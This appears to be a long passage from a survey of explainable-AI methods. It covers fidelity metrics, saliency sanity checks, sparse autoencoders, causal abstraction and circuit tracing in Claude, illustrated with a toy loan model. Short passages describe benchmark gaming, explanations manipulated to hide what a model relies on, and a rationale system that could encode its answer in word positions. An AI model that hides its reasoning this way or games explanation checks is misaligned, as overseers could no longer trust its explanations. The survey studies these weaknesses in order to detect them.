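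Prediction tests can reveal inaccurate explanations, but they may miss small inaccuracies. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people charts with highlighted regions that supposedly showed what a simulated AI had used to classify each chart. The highlighting overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. People predicted the AI less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Self-ratings tracked prediction accuracy only in the group with fully correct explanations, so they were uninformative for people who had been given inaccurate ones.

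Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI well but, when asked what pattern it used, described the wrong one. Sokol and Flach distinguish a functional understanding, such as knowing that a switch turns on a light, from a structural one, such as knowing how the circuit works. A functional understanding of the lender's model would let A work out whether a new application will succeed. An auditor who has to decide whether the lender's reasons are acceptable needs to know what the model uses, and could predict its decisions correctly without knowing this.

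## The case for fidelity to the model

People often use an explanation as evidence about a model, and false evidence can lead them to do the wrong thing. Shanklin and colleagues give the examples of a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant signs and a developer tracing the cause of a mistake. If the explanation gives the wrong features, however clearly it is written, the clinician relies on the diagnosis for bad reasons and the developer corrects the wrong part of the model.

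### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse fidelity with plausibility. One of their examples is a program trained to imitate explanations that people wrote. Its explanations resemble what a person would say about an output, but nothing in its training makes them reflect how the model made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible explanation with no fidelity may be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge might believe that the stated reasons are the ones behind a prediction of reoffending. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds a separate dimension, utility, which is whether the explanation helps users achieve their goals.

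Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions of an explanation should not be used to measure its fidelity. People who need the explanation don't already know how the model reached its decision, so they can judge only whether the explanation sounds right. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject scoring explanations against answers that people supplied in advance, because those answers reflect what people think the model should do, which may differ from what it does. For example, an evaluator who thinks that loans should depend only on income and savings would mark down an explanation of D's approval for mentioning the phone, even though the phone determined the outcome.

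An explanation can help people with a real task even if it is not faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, but the highlighting would reveal nothing about how the model reached its answers. Likewise, counting the mistaken refusals that loan officers catch would measure how useful an explanation is, even if it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg do describe one test of fidelity that involves people, called forward simulation. People predict what the model will do from only the input and the explanation, and researchers compare these predictions with what it actually does.

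Advocates of fidelity hold readable models to the same standard. A lender's scoring formula meets it because the formula is the calculation that produces the score, but a model that its designers describe as interpretable may not. Many language models compute attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each word. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that use.

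### Fidelity as a matter of degree

Requiring strict fidelity would rule out almost every explanation of a complex model, because a simplified account will differ from the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers keep finding such inputs and declaring one method after another unfaithful. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, on which tasks and for which inputs, so that people can decide whether it is faithful enough to use.

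The usual measure of a surrogate model's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the original. The table shows this share for three surrogates for the lender's formula, the last of which is the consultant's rule described earlier. The last column shows the share when applicants with a recent phone lose it and the others gain one.

| Rule for approval | Agreement on the ten applicants | Cases it gets wrong | Agreement after swapping phones |
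|---|---|---|---|
| Income at least 6 | 8 of 10 | D, H | 7 of 10 |
| Income at least 6 and savings at least 3 | 9 of 10 | D | 6 of 10 |
| Income at least 6 and savings at least 3, or a recent phone and income at least 5 | 10 of 10 | none | 8 of 10 |

Each added condition corrects one of the original cases. The savings condition, for example, changes the rule's prediction for H from approval to refusal. But after the swap, H has a recent phone and a score of 12, so the lender would approve the loan and the savings condition causes a new mistake. The second rule is more faithful than the first on the real applicants but less faithful on the altered ones. A fidelity score therefore means little without a description of the inputs used to measure it.

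Jacovi and Goldberg found that many fidelity tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The lender's formula and the third rule are a counterexample, since they agree on the original ten cases even though the formula adds points and the rule checks thresholds. Disagreement between a surrogate and the model is good evidence that the surrogate is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is right.

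### Measuring fidelity by changing the input

A feature attribution makes no decisions of its own, so researchers cannot count how often it agrees with the model. They usually change the input instead, and compare what happens to the model's score with what the attribution implies should happen. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define a measure of this kind:

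infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here x is the input, s(x) is the model's score for it, and I is the amount the test subtracts from each feature. The attribution φ gives each feature a weight, and φ · I, the sum of each weight times the amount subtracted, is the drop in score that the attribution predicts. The part in square brackets is the actual drop. The formula squares the difference between the two and averages it over many values of I, so lower results are better and zero means every prediction was exact.

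For the loan model, an explanation with weights of 1 for each income point, 1 for each savings point and 3 for a recent phone has zero infidelity, whatever the test subtracts. Suppose an explanation of D's approval gives the phone a weight of 1 instead and keeps the other weights the same. When the test removes D's phone, the explanation predicts a drop of 1 but the score drops by 3, so the squared error is 4. If the test removes income, savings and the phone equally often, one at a time, the infidelity is the average of the three squared errors, 4/3.

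When a model is not a simple sum, the best attribution depends on which changes the test makes. Yeh and colleagues proved that the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes with each feature, is best when the test makes very small changes to single features. When the test removes whole features one at a time, an attribution based on those removals is best. When it removes groups of features with certain probabilities, the game-theoretic values behind SHAP are best.

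Yeh and colleagues also measured sensitivity, how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Many researchers want similar cases to receive similar explanations. But low sensitivity does not guarantee fidelity, because a method that gives the same explanation for every input has the lowest possible sensitivity and explains nothing.

Other measures suit explanations that pick out a set of important inputs without giving them numbers. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven language data sets, uses two of these for models that highlight words in a text. If R is the highlighted set, then

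sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

In both formulas, s is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Sufficiency measures how far s falls when the model is given only the highlighted words. A small drop means those words can support the answer by themselves, so a lower sufficiency score is better, despite the name. Comprehensiveness measures how far s falls when the highlighted words are removed, and a large drop means the answer depended on them.

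If we use the lender's score instead of a probability, D's income and phone together have a sufficiency of 3 and a comprehensiveness of 8. Savings and phone together are worse on both measures, with 5 and 6. The two measures always rank D's sets in the same order, because the score is a sum and each point comes from an input either inside the set or outside it. The rankings can differ only when the inputs interact.

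### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of these three measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a small model with four inputs, each present or absent. The model's score is 20 when all four are present, and adding an input never lowers it. Removing the first input alone lowers the score by 12 points, and removing the second, third or fourth alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. The table shows how three attributions for this output perform. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two inputs with the highest attributions.

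| Attributions to the four inputs | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first, second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second, third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third, fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution does best on each measure. The one in the top row has zero infidelity because it exactly predicts the effect of removing any single input. But the first input contributes most of its value in combination with the others, and the model scores only 1 when given just the first and second. The top row therefore has the worst sufficiency of the three, and the bottom row has the best comprehensiveness, because removing the third and fourth inputs leaves only the first and second.

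Shanklin and colleagues trace these conflicting results, which don't come from noise or badly run tests, to three choices that every measure has to make. The first is what the explanation claims about the model, for example that the output depends on the named inputs, or that those inputs are enough to produce it. The second is which altered inputs should count as evidence for or against the claim. The third is how to combine the results into one number. They rewrote eight published measures in these terms and found that all eight check a claim against the model's scores but differ in the claim, the comparisons or the way of combining them. They conclude that researchers share a general idea of fidelity that leaves these choices open.

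How to combine results is also a choice, as the loan surrogates show. On average, the second rule is 90% faithful, but an auditor looking for unfair criteria might care more about the worst case. Among the real applicants, the rule gets only D wrong, and D's approval depended on the phone.

Developers can also game the measures. *ERASER*'s two formulas require running the model on texts with words removed. Such texts may be rare in normal use, so a developer can change how the model handles them without changing its performance on whole texts. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploited this weakness. On a data set of medical evidence, it raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen highlights from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, remained at 58.2. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence of fidelity if the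 developer had a reason to aim for it.

### Randomising the model

An explanation of a model should change if the model changes completely. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test saliency methods in two ways. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network cannot have learned any real relationship between images and labels, so its explanations should differ from those of a normally trained one.

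Plain gradients and a related method, GradCAM, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and a method that combines it with GradCAM failed. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while computing the gradient and produces sharper pictures. The highlighting from both failed methods barely changed when every weight in the network was random. It resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in an image without using a trained model. Outlines often coincide with the object that a viewer expects to matter, so the pictures were plausible though they contained almost no information about the network.

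Some methods fell in between. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After several layers had lost their learned weights, a bird was still visible in its output, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled, so they no longer matched the original attributions on which pixels counted for or against the label. Someone looking only at where the highlighting fell could have missed the change.

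Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later questioned what a failed test proves in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a random network and a trained one might both respond mainly to it. Similar highlighting would then be correct for both. They designed tasks in which the two networks should respond differently. In one, each image put two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one, so it passed the test.

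Passing the test is not strong evidence of fidelity either. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a method that highlights random pixels gets an excellent score, because two random patterns never look alike. They also argue that a faithful explanation should sometimes stay partly the same after randomisation. If the lower layers of a network filter out the grass in a photograph, scrambling the upper layers cannot make the grass matter. When they instead blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and recorded the effect on the network's output, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues still accept that explanations should depend on the model, but they object to ranking methods by how much their explanations change.

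Researchers have since applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each item stands for a recognisable concept. Another language model then describes each item, and an automatic test checks how well the description predicts where the item appears in a text.

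*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. In many settings the descriptions scored about equally well for both, although the random copies had learned nothing. The scores missed a difference between the dictionaries. Items from the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular words or word pieces, while items from the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of text, as items representing abstract concepts would.

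In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. Versions whose random components stayed fixed or nearly fixed during training scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also scored close to the fully trained ones on tests of whether items match known concepts and whether editing an item changes the model's behaviour as intended. In a separate experiment on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a model's activations fairly well with a dictionary that has little to do with how the activations arose. These experiments show that the usual scores cannot establish that an autoencoder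 has found anything real, although, like the work on images, they do not rule out that it sometimes does.

### Training a model to give better explanations

Plausible explanations often differ from faithful ones, and a developer might try to bring them together by changing the model. In explanation-guided learning, people mark the part of each training image that should matter, and the developer uses these marks to steer the network towards it. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether this works. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a cue that indicated the correct label in up to 95% of the training images. The cue was a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole picture. They tested the networks on images in which the cue was random, so that a network relying on it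 would make mistakes.

They measured plausibility by how much of the explanation fell on the clothing, and robustness by accuracy once the cue had become useless. To measure fidelity, they removed parts of the image in the order the explanation ranked them and checked whether the highest-ranked parts affected the output most.

Methods that rewarded the network for explanations centred on the clothing increased plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised test accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Another method also trained the network on copies of the images that showed only the clothing. It improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, with smaller gains in plausibility. Neither approach reliably improved fidelity. In the setting with the strongest background cue, training on the clothing alone made the network more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, yet fidelity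 fell for all six explanation methods that Dembinsky and colleagues tried.

The networks trained on images with a coloured square in the corner suggest how this can happen. Without guidance, a network may rely heavily on the square, and an explanation that highlights the square is faithful but implausible. When Dembinsky and colleagues combined all their guidance methods, the network relied more on the clothing and its explanations highlighted the clothing more, but fidelity fell. They interpret this as the explanations changing more than the network did. A reviewer who saw only the improved explanations could conclude that the network no longer relied on the square, even though it still influenced some of the predictions.

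This is a strong argument for measuring fidelity separately, since the faithful explanation is the one that would have led a developer to the square. It also shows that fidelity is limited as a goal, because an explanation can become more faithful without the model improving. The experiment used small artificial images and mostly one type of network, so the effect sizes may differ elsewhere. Dembinsky and colleagues add that post-hoc explanations can be deliberately manipulated, so a developer could use them to hide what a model's output really depends on.

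### Is fidelity too vague to be a goal?

A critic could take this disagreement as a reason to abandon fidelity. Shanklin and colleagues cite researchers who concluded that, at least for neural networks that process graphs, fidelity may not be "a sensible design goal". Even Jacovi and Goldberg, two of its best-known advocates, found the requirement incomplete. Their paper *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) studies systems in which one component selects words from a text and another makes a prediction from those words alone. By the usual standard, the selected words are a faithful explanation, because the predicting component received nothing else.

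The first component could nevertheless decide the answer itself and pass it on in code, for example by selecting words from the beginning of a text for one answer and from the end for another. A reader would assume that the meaning of the words mattered when only their position did. To see whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate model to guess the system's prediction from the positions of the selected words alone. On a news data set where random guessing would be right 25% of the time, the model was right 35–42% of the time, depending on the system. Nothing in the systems' design prevented them from using such a code, though this result does not prove that they did.

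Jacovi and Goldberg respond with a more specific requirement, that an explanation should be true of the model as readers will understand it. They propose a system that first makes its prediction from the whole text, then selects words as evidence for that prediction and verifies that those words support it. The system therefore presents the highlighted words only as evidence for a decision it has already made.

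Shanklin and colleagues give a similar answer to the wider objection. Calling an explanation "accurate" is incomplete until someone specifies the claim it contains, but the model's behaviour then determines whether that claim is true. For example, the table gives three ways to test the notice that lists low income and low savings as the reasons for A's refusal.

| What the notice might claim | Test | Result |
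|---|---|---|
| A would have got the loan with the income and savings of an average applicant | Replace A's points with 5.3 and 3.2 | Score 8.5, refused, so the claim is false |
| A would have got the loan with the income and savings of an average approved applicant | Replace A's points with 6.4 and 3.8 | Score 10.2, approved, so the claim is true |
| A's income and savings were enough for a refusal, whatever phone A had | Give A a recent phone | Score 10, approved, so the claim is false |

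The notice is vague, but each of the claims has a definite answer. Which claim the lender should make depends on the purpose of the explanation and any rules that apply to it, and can't be determined from the general idea of fidelity. For credit notices, the law partly determines the choice. A lender that could choose the claim after seeing the results would naturally choose the middle row. Shanklin and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who reports a fidelity score state the claim, the comparisons and the method of combining them, and give reasons for each choice.

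## The case for causal explanations

People often ask for an explanation because they are thinking of changing something. Applicant A wonders whether a different application would have succeeded, and a developer wonders which part of a model to repair. To predict the result of a change, they need to know what produces the outcome, not just what usually accompanies it. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) say that explainable AI aims to explain why a model makes its predictions, and that for many purposes this requires a causal explanation, which identifies the details that make a difference to the output.

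### Causes in the model and causes in the world

In the loan example, someone might want to explain the lender's decision or the applicant's repayment. The phone is a cause only of the lender's decision. A causal claim about an AI system is therefore ambiguous until someone says which outcome it concerns.

Causes in the model are much easier to study than causes in the world. Anyone with access to the lender's formula can change one input, keep the rest fixed and compute the new score. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and change every number inside a neural network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. A lender that wants to know what causes repayment can't observe how the same borrower would have acted in different circumstances, so it would have to run an experiment, such as giving phones to randomly chosen borrowers, or rely on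 assumptions about which factors influence which.

A model can be right about the data and easy to read, yet still mislead people about causes in the world. In the best-known example, a 1990s project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care brought their death rate below that of other patients. They then trained a newer kind of readable model, which adds up separate contributions from each input and from some pairs of inputs, and found that it also gave patients with asthma a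 lower risk.

This model does well on several of the criteria. Doctors could read each term's contribution, and the explanation was faithful because the model calculated its prediction from those contributions. The asthma term was also a true cause of the model's output, since recording asthma for a patient lowered the predicted risk. But using the prediction to decide who needed care would have been dangerous. If a hospital had sent patients with asthma home because of their low predicted risk, it would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

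People caught the problem by reading the model, which supports Rudin's case for readable models. The original project had also trained a more accurate neural network, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because it might have contained similar errors that nobody could see. But doctors recognised the asthma rule as dangerous only because they already knew about asthma, and might have accepted an equally misleading rule about a less familiar condition. Caruana and colleagues suggested deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand, which requires the same medical knowledge.

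### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges questions about causes on a three-rung ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the ladder in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* to judge research on how language models work internally. The lender's formula can illustrate all three rungs.

| Rung | Question | Answer for the ten applicants |
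|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the lender approve owners of recent phones more often? | Yes, three of the four owners, compared with two of the other six |
| Intervention | How many applicants would the lender approve if everyone had a recent phone, and if nobody did? | Eight with phones, three without |
| Counterfactual | Would A, whom the lender refused, have got the loan with a recent phone? | Yes, because 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 |

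Evidence from one rung does not, by itself, support a claim on a higher rung. The association between recent phones and repayment does not show that handing out phones would increase repayment. Evidence from an intervention can also fall short of a counterfactual claim. The totals of eight and three show that phones would add five approvals, but not which applicants would gain them. The lender would approve A, D, H, J and K only with a phone, approve B, C and F even without one, and refuse E and G either way. An auditor who knew only the totals could not tell A whether a phone would have helped.

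The ladder also shows that a surrogate's fidelity score is only evidence of association. The consultant's rule, the third surrogate in the discussion of fidelity, matches the lender's decisions on all ten applicants, but it gives A the wrong answer about a recent phone and understates the phone's overall effect. It would approve seven applicants if everyone had a recent phone and four if nobody did, so an auditor relying on it would conclude that phones add three approvals when they add five. A surrogate with perfect fidelity on the recorded cases can therefore understate the influence of the input that worries the auditor.

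Feature attributions can lead to a similar mistake. SHAP assigns 1.2 points of A's shortfall to the phone, so A might infer that getting a recent phone would raise the score from 7 to 8.2, when it would actually raise it to 10. The attribution is smaller than this 3-point gain because SHAP compares A with the average of the ten applicants, four of whom already have a recent phone.

Joshi and colleagues place SHAP and LIME on the association rung because neither intervenes on the process that generated the data. This classification is right for claims about the world but too strict for claims about the model. LIME queries the model on altered inputs, and Joshi and colleagues count altering a language model's prompt as an intervention.

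### Where studies of language models stand

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property, such as whether a text is positive or negative, from a model's activations. Joshi and colleagues put probes on the association rung. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. They describe a probe that identified parts of speech with more than 97% accuracy from the activations of BERT, an early language model. When other researchers removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

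Sparse autoencoders are on the same rung. Without changing the model, researchers can reconstruct activations from the dictionary and predict where an item will appear, so neither result shows what the item does. This helps explain why Heap and colleagues found high description scores for networks with random weights.

Studies of circuits provide causal evidence by intervening on the network. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for a particular behaviour. They test it by switching off components, or by replacing their activations with those from another input, and measuring how the output changes. A large change shows that the components affect the behaviour on the tested prompts, but not that they are the only components that could produce it, because networks often have several routes to the same output. According to the survey *Understanding AI from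 the Inside* (2026), a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

Counterfactual claims concern a single run of the model. If a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", a researcher might ask what it would have written if one layer's activation had been replaced with the one from a prompt about the Colosseum. On Pearl's account, the researcher answers this by inferring from the original run everything that influenced it, making the change, and recomputing the output with the other influences fixed. Joshi and colleagues think researchers can rarely justify all three steps.

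This may be too pessimistic for a plain change to an activation, because a researcher can rerun the same network on the same prompt with nothing else altered. Claims about concepts are harder to establish. To claim that a model would have refused a request if it had been more "honest", a researcher has to show that the altered activations represent honesty and not a mixture of honesty, formality and other things.

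Joshi and colleagues also checked whether researchers word their claims to match their evidence. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and had a language model, with human oversight, place each claim and its supporting method on the ladder. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. A typical example is writing that a model "encodes" a concept when a probe has only detected it. The estimate is rough, because the share ranged from 34% to 66% when seven language models repeated the classification. It also measures how claims are worded, not whether the findings are correct. Many researchers use "encodes" loosely, but a regulator reading a paper's summary may not know that.

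### Changing Texas to California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an intervention inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. The researchers gave the model a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it completed the sentence with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers took five steps to investigate which it had done.

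1. They trained a *replacement model* to imitate part of Claude's computation using 30 million units called features. Many of these features respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. (They are not the same as the input features in a feature attribution.)
2. They traced which features contributed to the answer and put related ones into groups. The resulting diagram suggested that "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.
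3. They suppressed one group at a time in Claude itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude's answer was no longer a capital.
4. They repeated the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the corresponding "California" features.
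5. They returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. Claude answered "Sacramento".

If the "Texas" features had only accompanied the answer without causing it, replacing them should not have changed it. The test was also demanding because the explanation predicted the specific new answer, and Lindsey and colleagues had labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects.

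The main limit is that the features belong to the replacement model, not to Claude. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method, the best replacement for a smaller model chose the same next word or word piece as that model on only 50% of test prompts. The researchers add a correction for each prompt they study to make the outputs match exactly, but the replacement may still reach its output in a different way from the original model.

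Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, conclude that the intervention in the Dallas example reduces this problem without removing it. Claude itself produced "Sacramento", and a replacement that badly misrepresented Claude would tend to predict effects that then failed to appear. The tests are also coarse, because Ameisen and colleagues usually change many features together, at whichever layer gives the largest effect. They could predict the effects of a change reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well after many layers.

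*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identifies one way this type of replacement can go wrong. In a small artificial network whose workings were known, the replacement could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of separate one-step paths with the same output, and the pressure to use few features at a time encouraged this. For the Dallas example, this casts more doubt on the shortcut than on the "Texas" step, because the error hides intermediate steps rather than inventing them.

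Lindsey and colleagues report that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published successes are not a representative sample. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented the method, including for models with public weights, so other researchers can now look for their own examples.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

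In one sense, researchers already have a complete causal explanation of any network whose weights they have, because they can list every multiplication that leads to an output. Geiger and colleagues observe that such a list gives people no understanding. People want a short algorithm in familiar terms, and the theory of causal abstraction defines when such an algorithm is true of a network. Each variable in the algorithm must correspond to some part of the network's activations, and changing the variable must have the same effect as changing those activations.

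Researchers check this with an *interchange intervention*. Suppose a neural network reproduces the lender's decisions perfectly. One hypothesis is that it first adds income and savings to get a figure for wealth, and then adds the phone bonus. To test this, a researcher runs the network on H, whose wealth is 9, and saves the activations that supposedly hold the wealth figure. The researcher then runs the network on E, who has a wealth of 5 and a recent phone, and replaces E's wealth activations with H's. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now compute 9 + 3 = 12 and approve the loan. The network normally refuses both E and H, so it could not produce this approval by repeating either decision. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches that of the hypothesized algorithm. The Dallas experiment used the same logic, with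 the state as the variable.

A related method, causal scrubbing, swaps activations when doing so should have no effect. H and J both have a wealth of 9, so exchanging their wealth activations should not change either decision.

These tests are valuable because different algorithms can produce identical outputs. For example, the network might instead add the phone bonus to income first, and then add savings. Every applicant would get the same score as before, so comparing decisions could not distinguish the two algorithms. Interchange interventions are supposed to distinguish them, because the algorithms have different intermediate variables.

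### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Causal tests often fail to single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could do the whole task alone, and found 85 that made no mistakes. On average, each circuit could be read as a combination of simple logical operations in about 536 ways, all consistent with its activations.

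They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 perfect matches in total. A researcher who tried only one would have found a perfect score and could easily have reported that the network used that algorithm.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the improvement stopped at about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They could not enumerate explanations of a language model, so nobody knows how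 severe the problem is there.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more basic difficulty. Before swapping wealth activations, a researcher has to decide how to find the network's representation of wealth. Researchers usually look for a weighted sum of the numbers in a layer, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complicated transformations, provided they are reversible. Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers may use any such transformation, every network matches every algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions.

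Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with random weights, using a task in which the model has to work out who receives an object in a sentence. Although the models had learned nothing, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%, because the transformation was complex enough to produce this result by itself. Allowing only linear transformations avoids the problem but assumes that networks store concepts linearly, and there is good evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler transformations were enough as training progressed, so the complexity of the transformation indicates something about what a model has learned. However, they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

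Several explanations can pass, and whether that matters depends on what people want to use them for. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If A only wants to know what effect a recent phone would have, it makes no difference whether the lender's network adds the bonus to income or to wealth.

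It matters more when people rely on an explanation beyond the inputs used to test it. Joshi and colleagues give examples in which researchers edited a model to change a fact, but the original answer returned when someone rephrased the question. Explanations that make the same predictions on every tested prompt may differ on the next one, and the test results alone do not show which to believe. The Dallas experiment is therefore good evidence that the "Texas" features influence the answer, but much weaker evidence that the published diagram is the only correct account of how Claude reached it.

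### Do causal models remove the trade-offs?

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, argue that causal methods could reduce conflicts between fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and accuracy. They say many of these trade-offs arise because developers suppress or keep all the correlations in their data together, while a causal model could suppress only the harmful ones. Their argument concerns goals for AI in general, so it bears only partly on the five criteria for explanations.

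They tested the idea on simulated hospital data by predicting which patients would be readmitted. In the simulation, age affects readmission legitimately through laboratory results and unfairly through insurance type, and measurement errors differ between hospitals. The causal model used only the laboratory results and the hospital. Of the five methods tested, it scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A method that used less causal knowledge but trained on data from more hospitals did best on robustness.

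The causal model was certain to get a perfect explainability score, because the score measured the share of variation in the predictions that came from causally justified inputs, and the model had no other inputs. The result is therefore not evidence that the causal model is easier to explain. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a sound evaluation would need human participants. They also gave the causal model the correct diagram of causes, which a real hospital would have to work out, and tested only one set of simulated conditions. They conclude that causality can soften or resolve trade-offs, but accept that some conflicts will remain.

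A causal approach could remove some of the conflicts in the loan model. The lender could drop the phone bonus and score people only on income and savings, the two causes of repayment. A faithful explanation of a refusal would then name only things that affect repayment, and nobody could get a loan by borrowing a phone. The lender in this example would lose no accuracy, because it knows everything that matters to repayment. Real lenders know less, so they may lose accuracy by giving up a useful proxy, as the German furniture shop might have done without its device data.

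Other conflicts would remain. A causal model with hundreds of variables could be as hard to read as any other large model, and its owner could still keep it secret. A causal redesign also would not explain decisions the existing model has already made. For example, an explanation of D's approval that named only causes of repayment would leave out the phone, which decided the case.

### Explanations that name no cause

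A different objection is that some good explanations are not causal at all. A developer might ask why a network with no hidden layers never learns XOR, however long the training lasts. Such a network multiplies its two inputs by weights *a* and *b* and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. To compute XOR, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- 0 ≤ t, so that it outputs 0 when both inputs are 0
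- a > t and b > t, so that it outputs 1 when only one input is 1
- a + b ≤ t, so that it outputs 0 when both inputs are 1

The two conditions in the middle line imply that a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights can work. The argument explains the failure completely without identifying any event or component that caused it.

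A defender of causal explanation can reply that the failure still depends on the lack of a hidden layer, because adding one would make XOR possible. That is true, and an experiment could have revealed it. But no number of failed training runs could have shown that every choice of weights must fail, which is the developer's reason to stop adjusting them.

Similar past cases helped the undergraduates in the earlier experiment predict a model's behaviour, but they do not identify a cause either. The lender might tell A that it also refused H, who has three more income points and one fewer savings point. H's refusal did not cause A's, but A could correctly infer from it that a higher income might not have been enough. A could not learn from the comparison that a recent phone would have got either of them a loan.

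## The case for explanations that can be acted on

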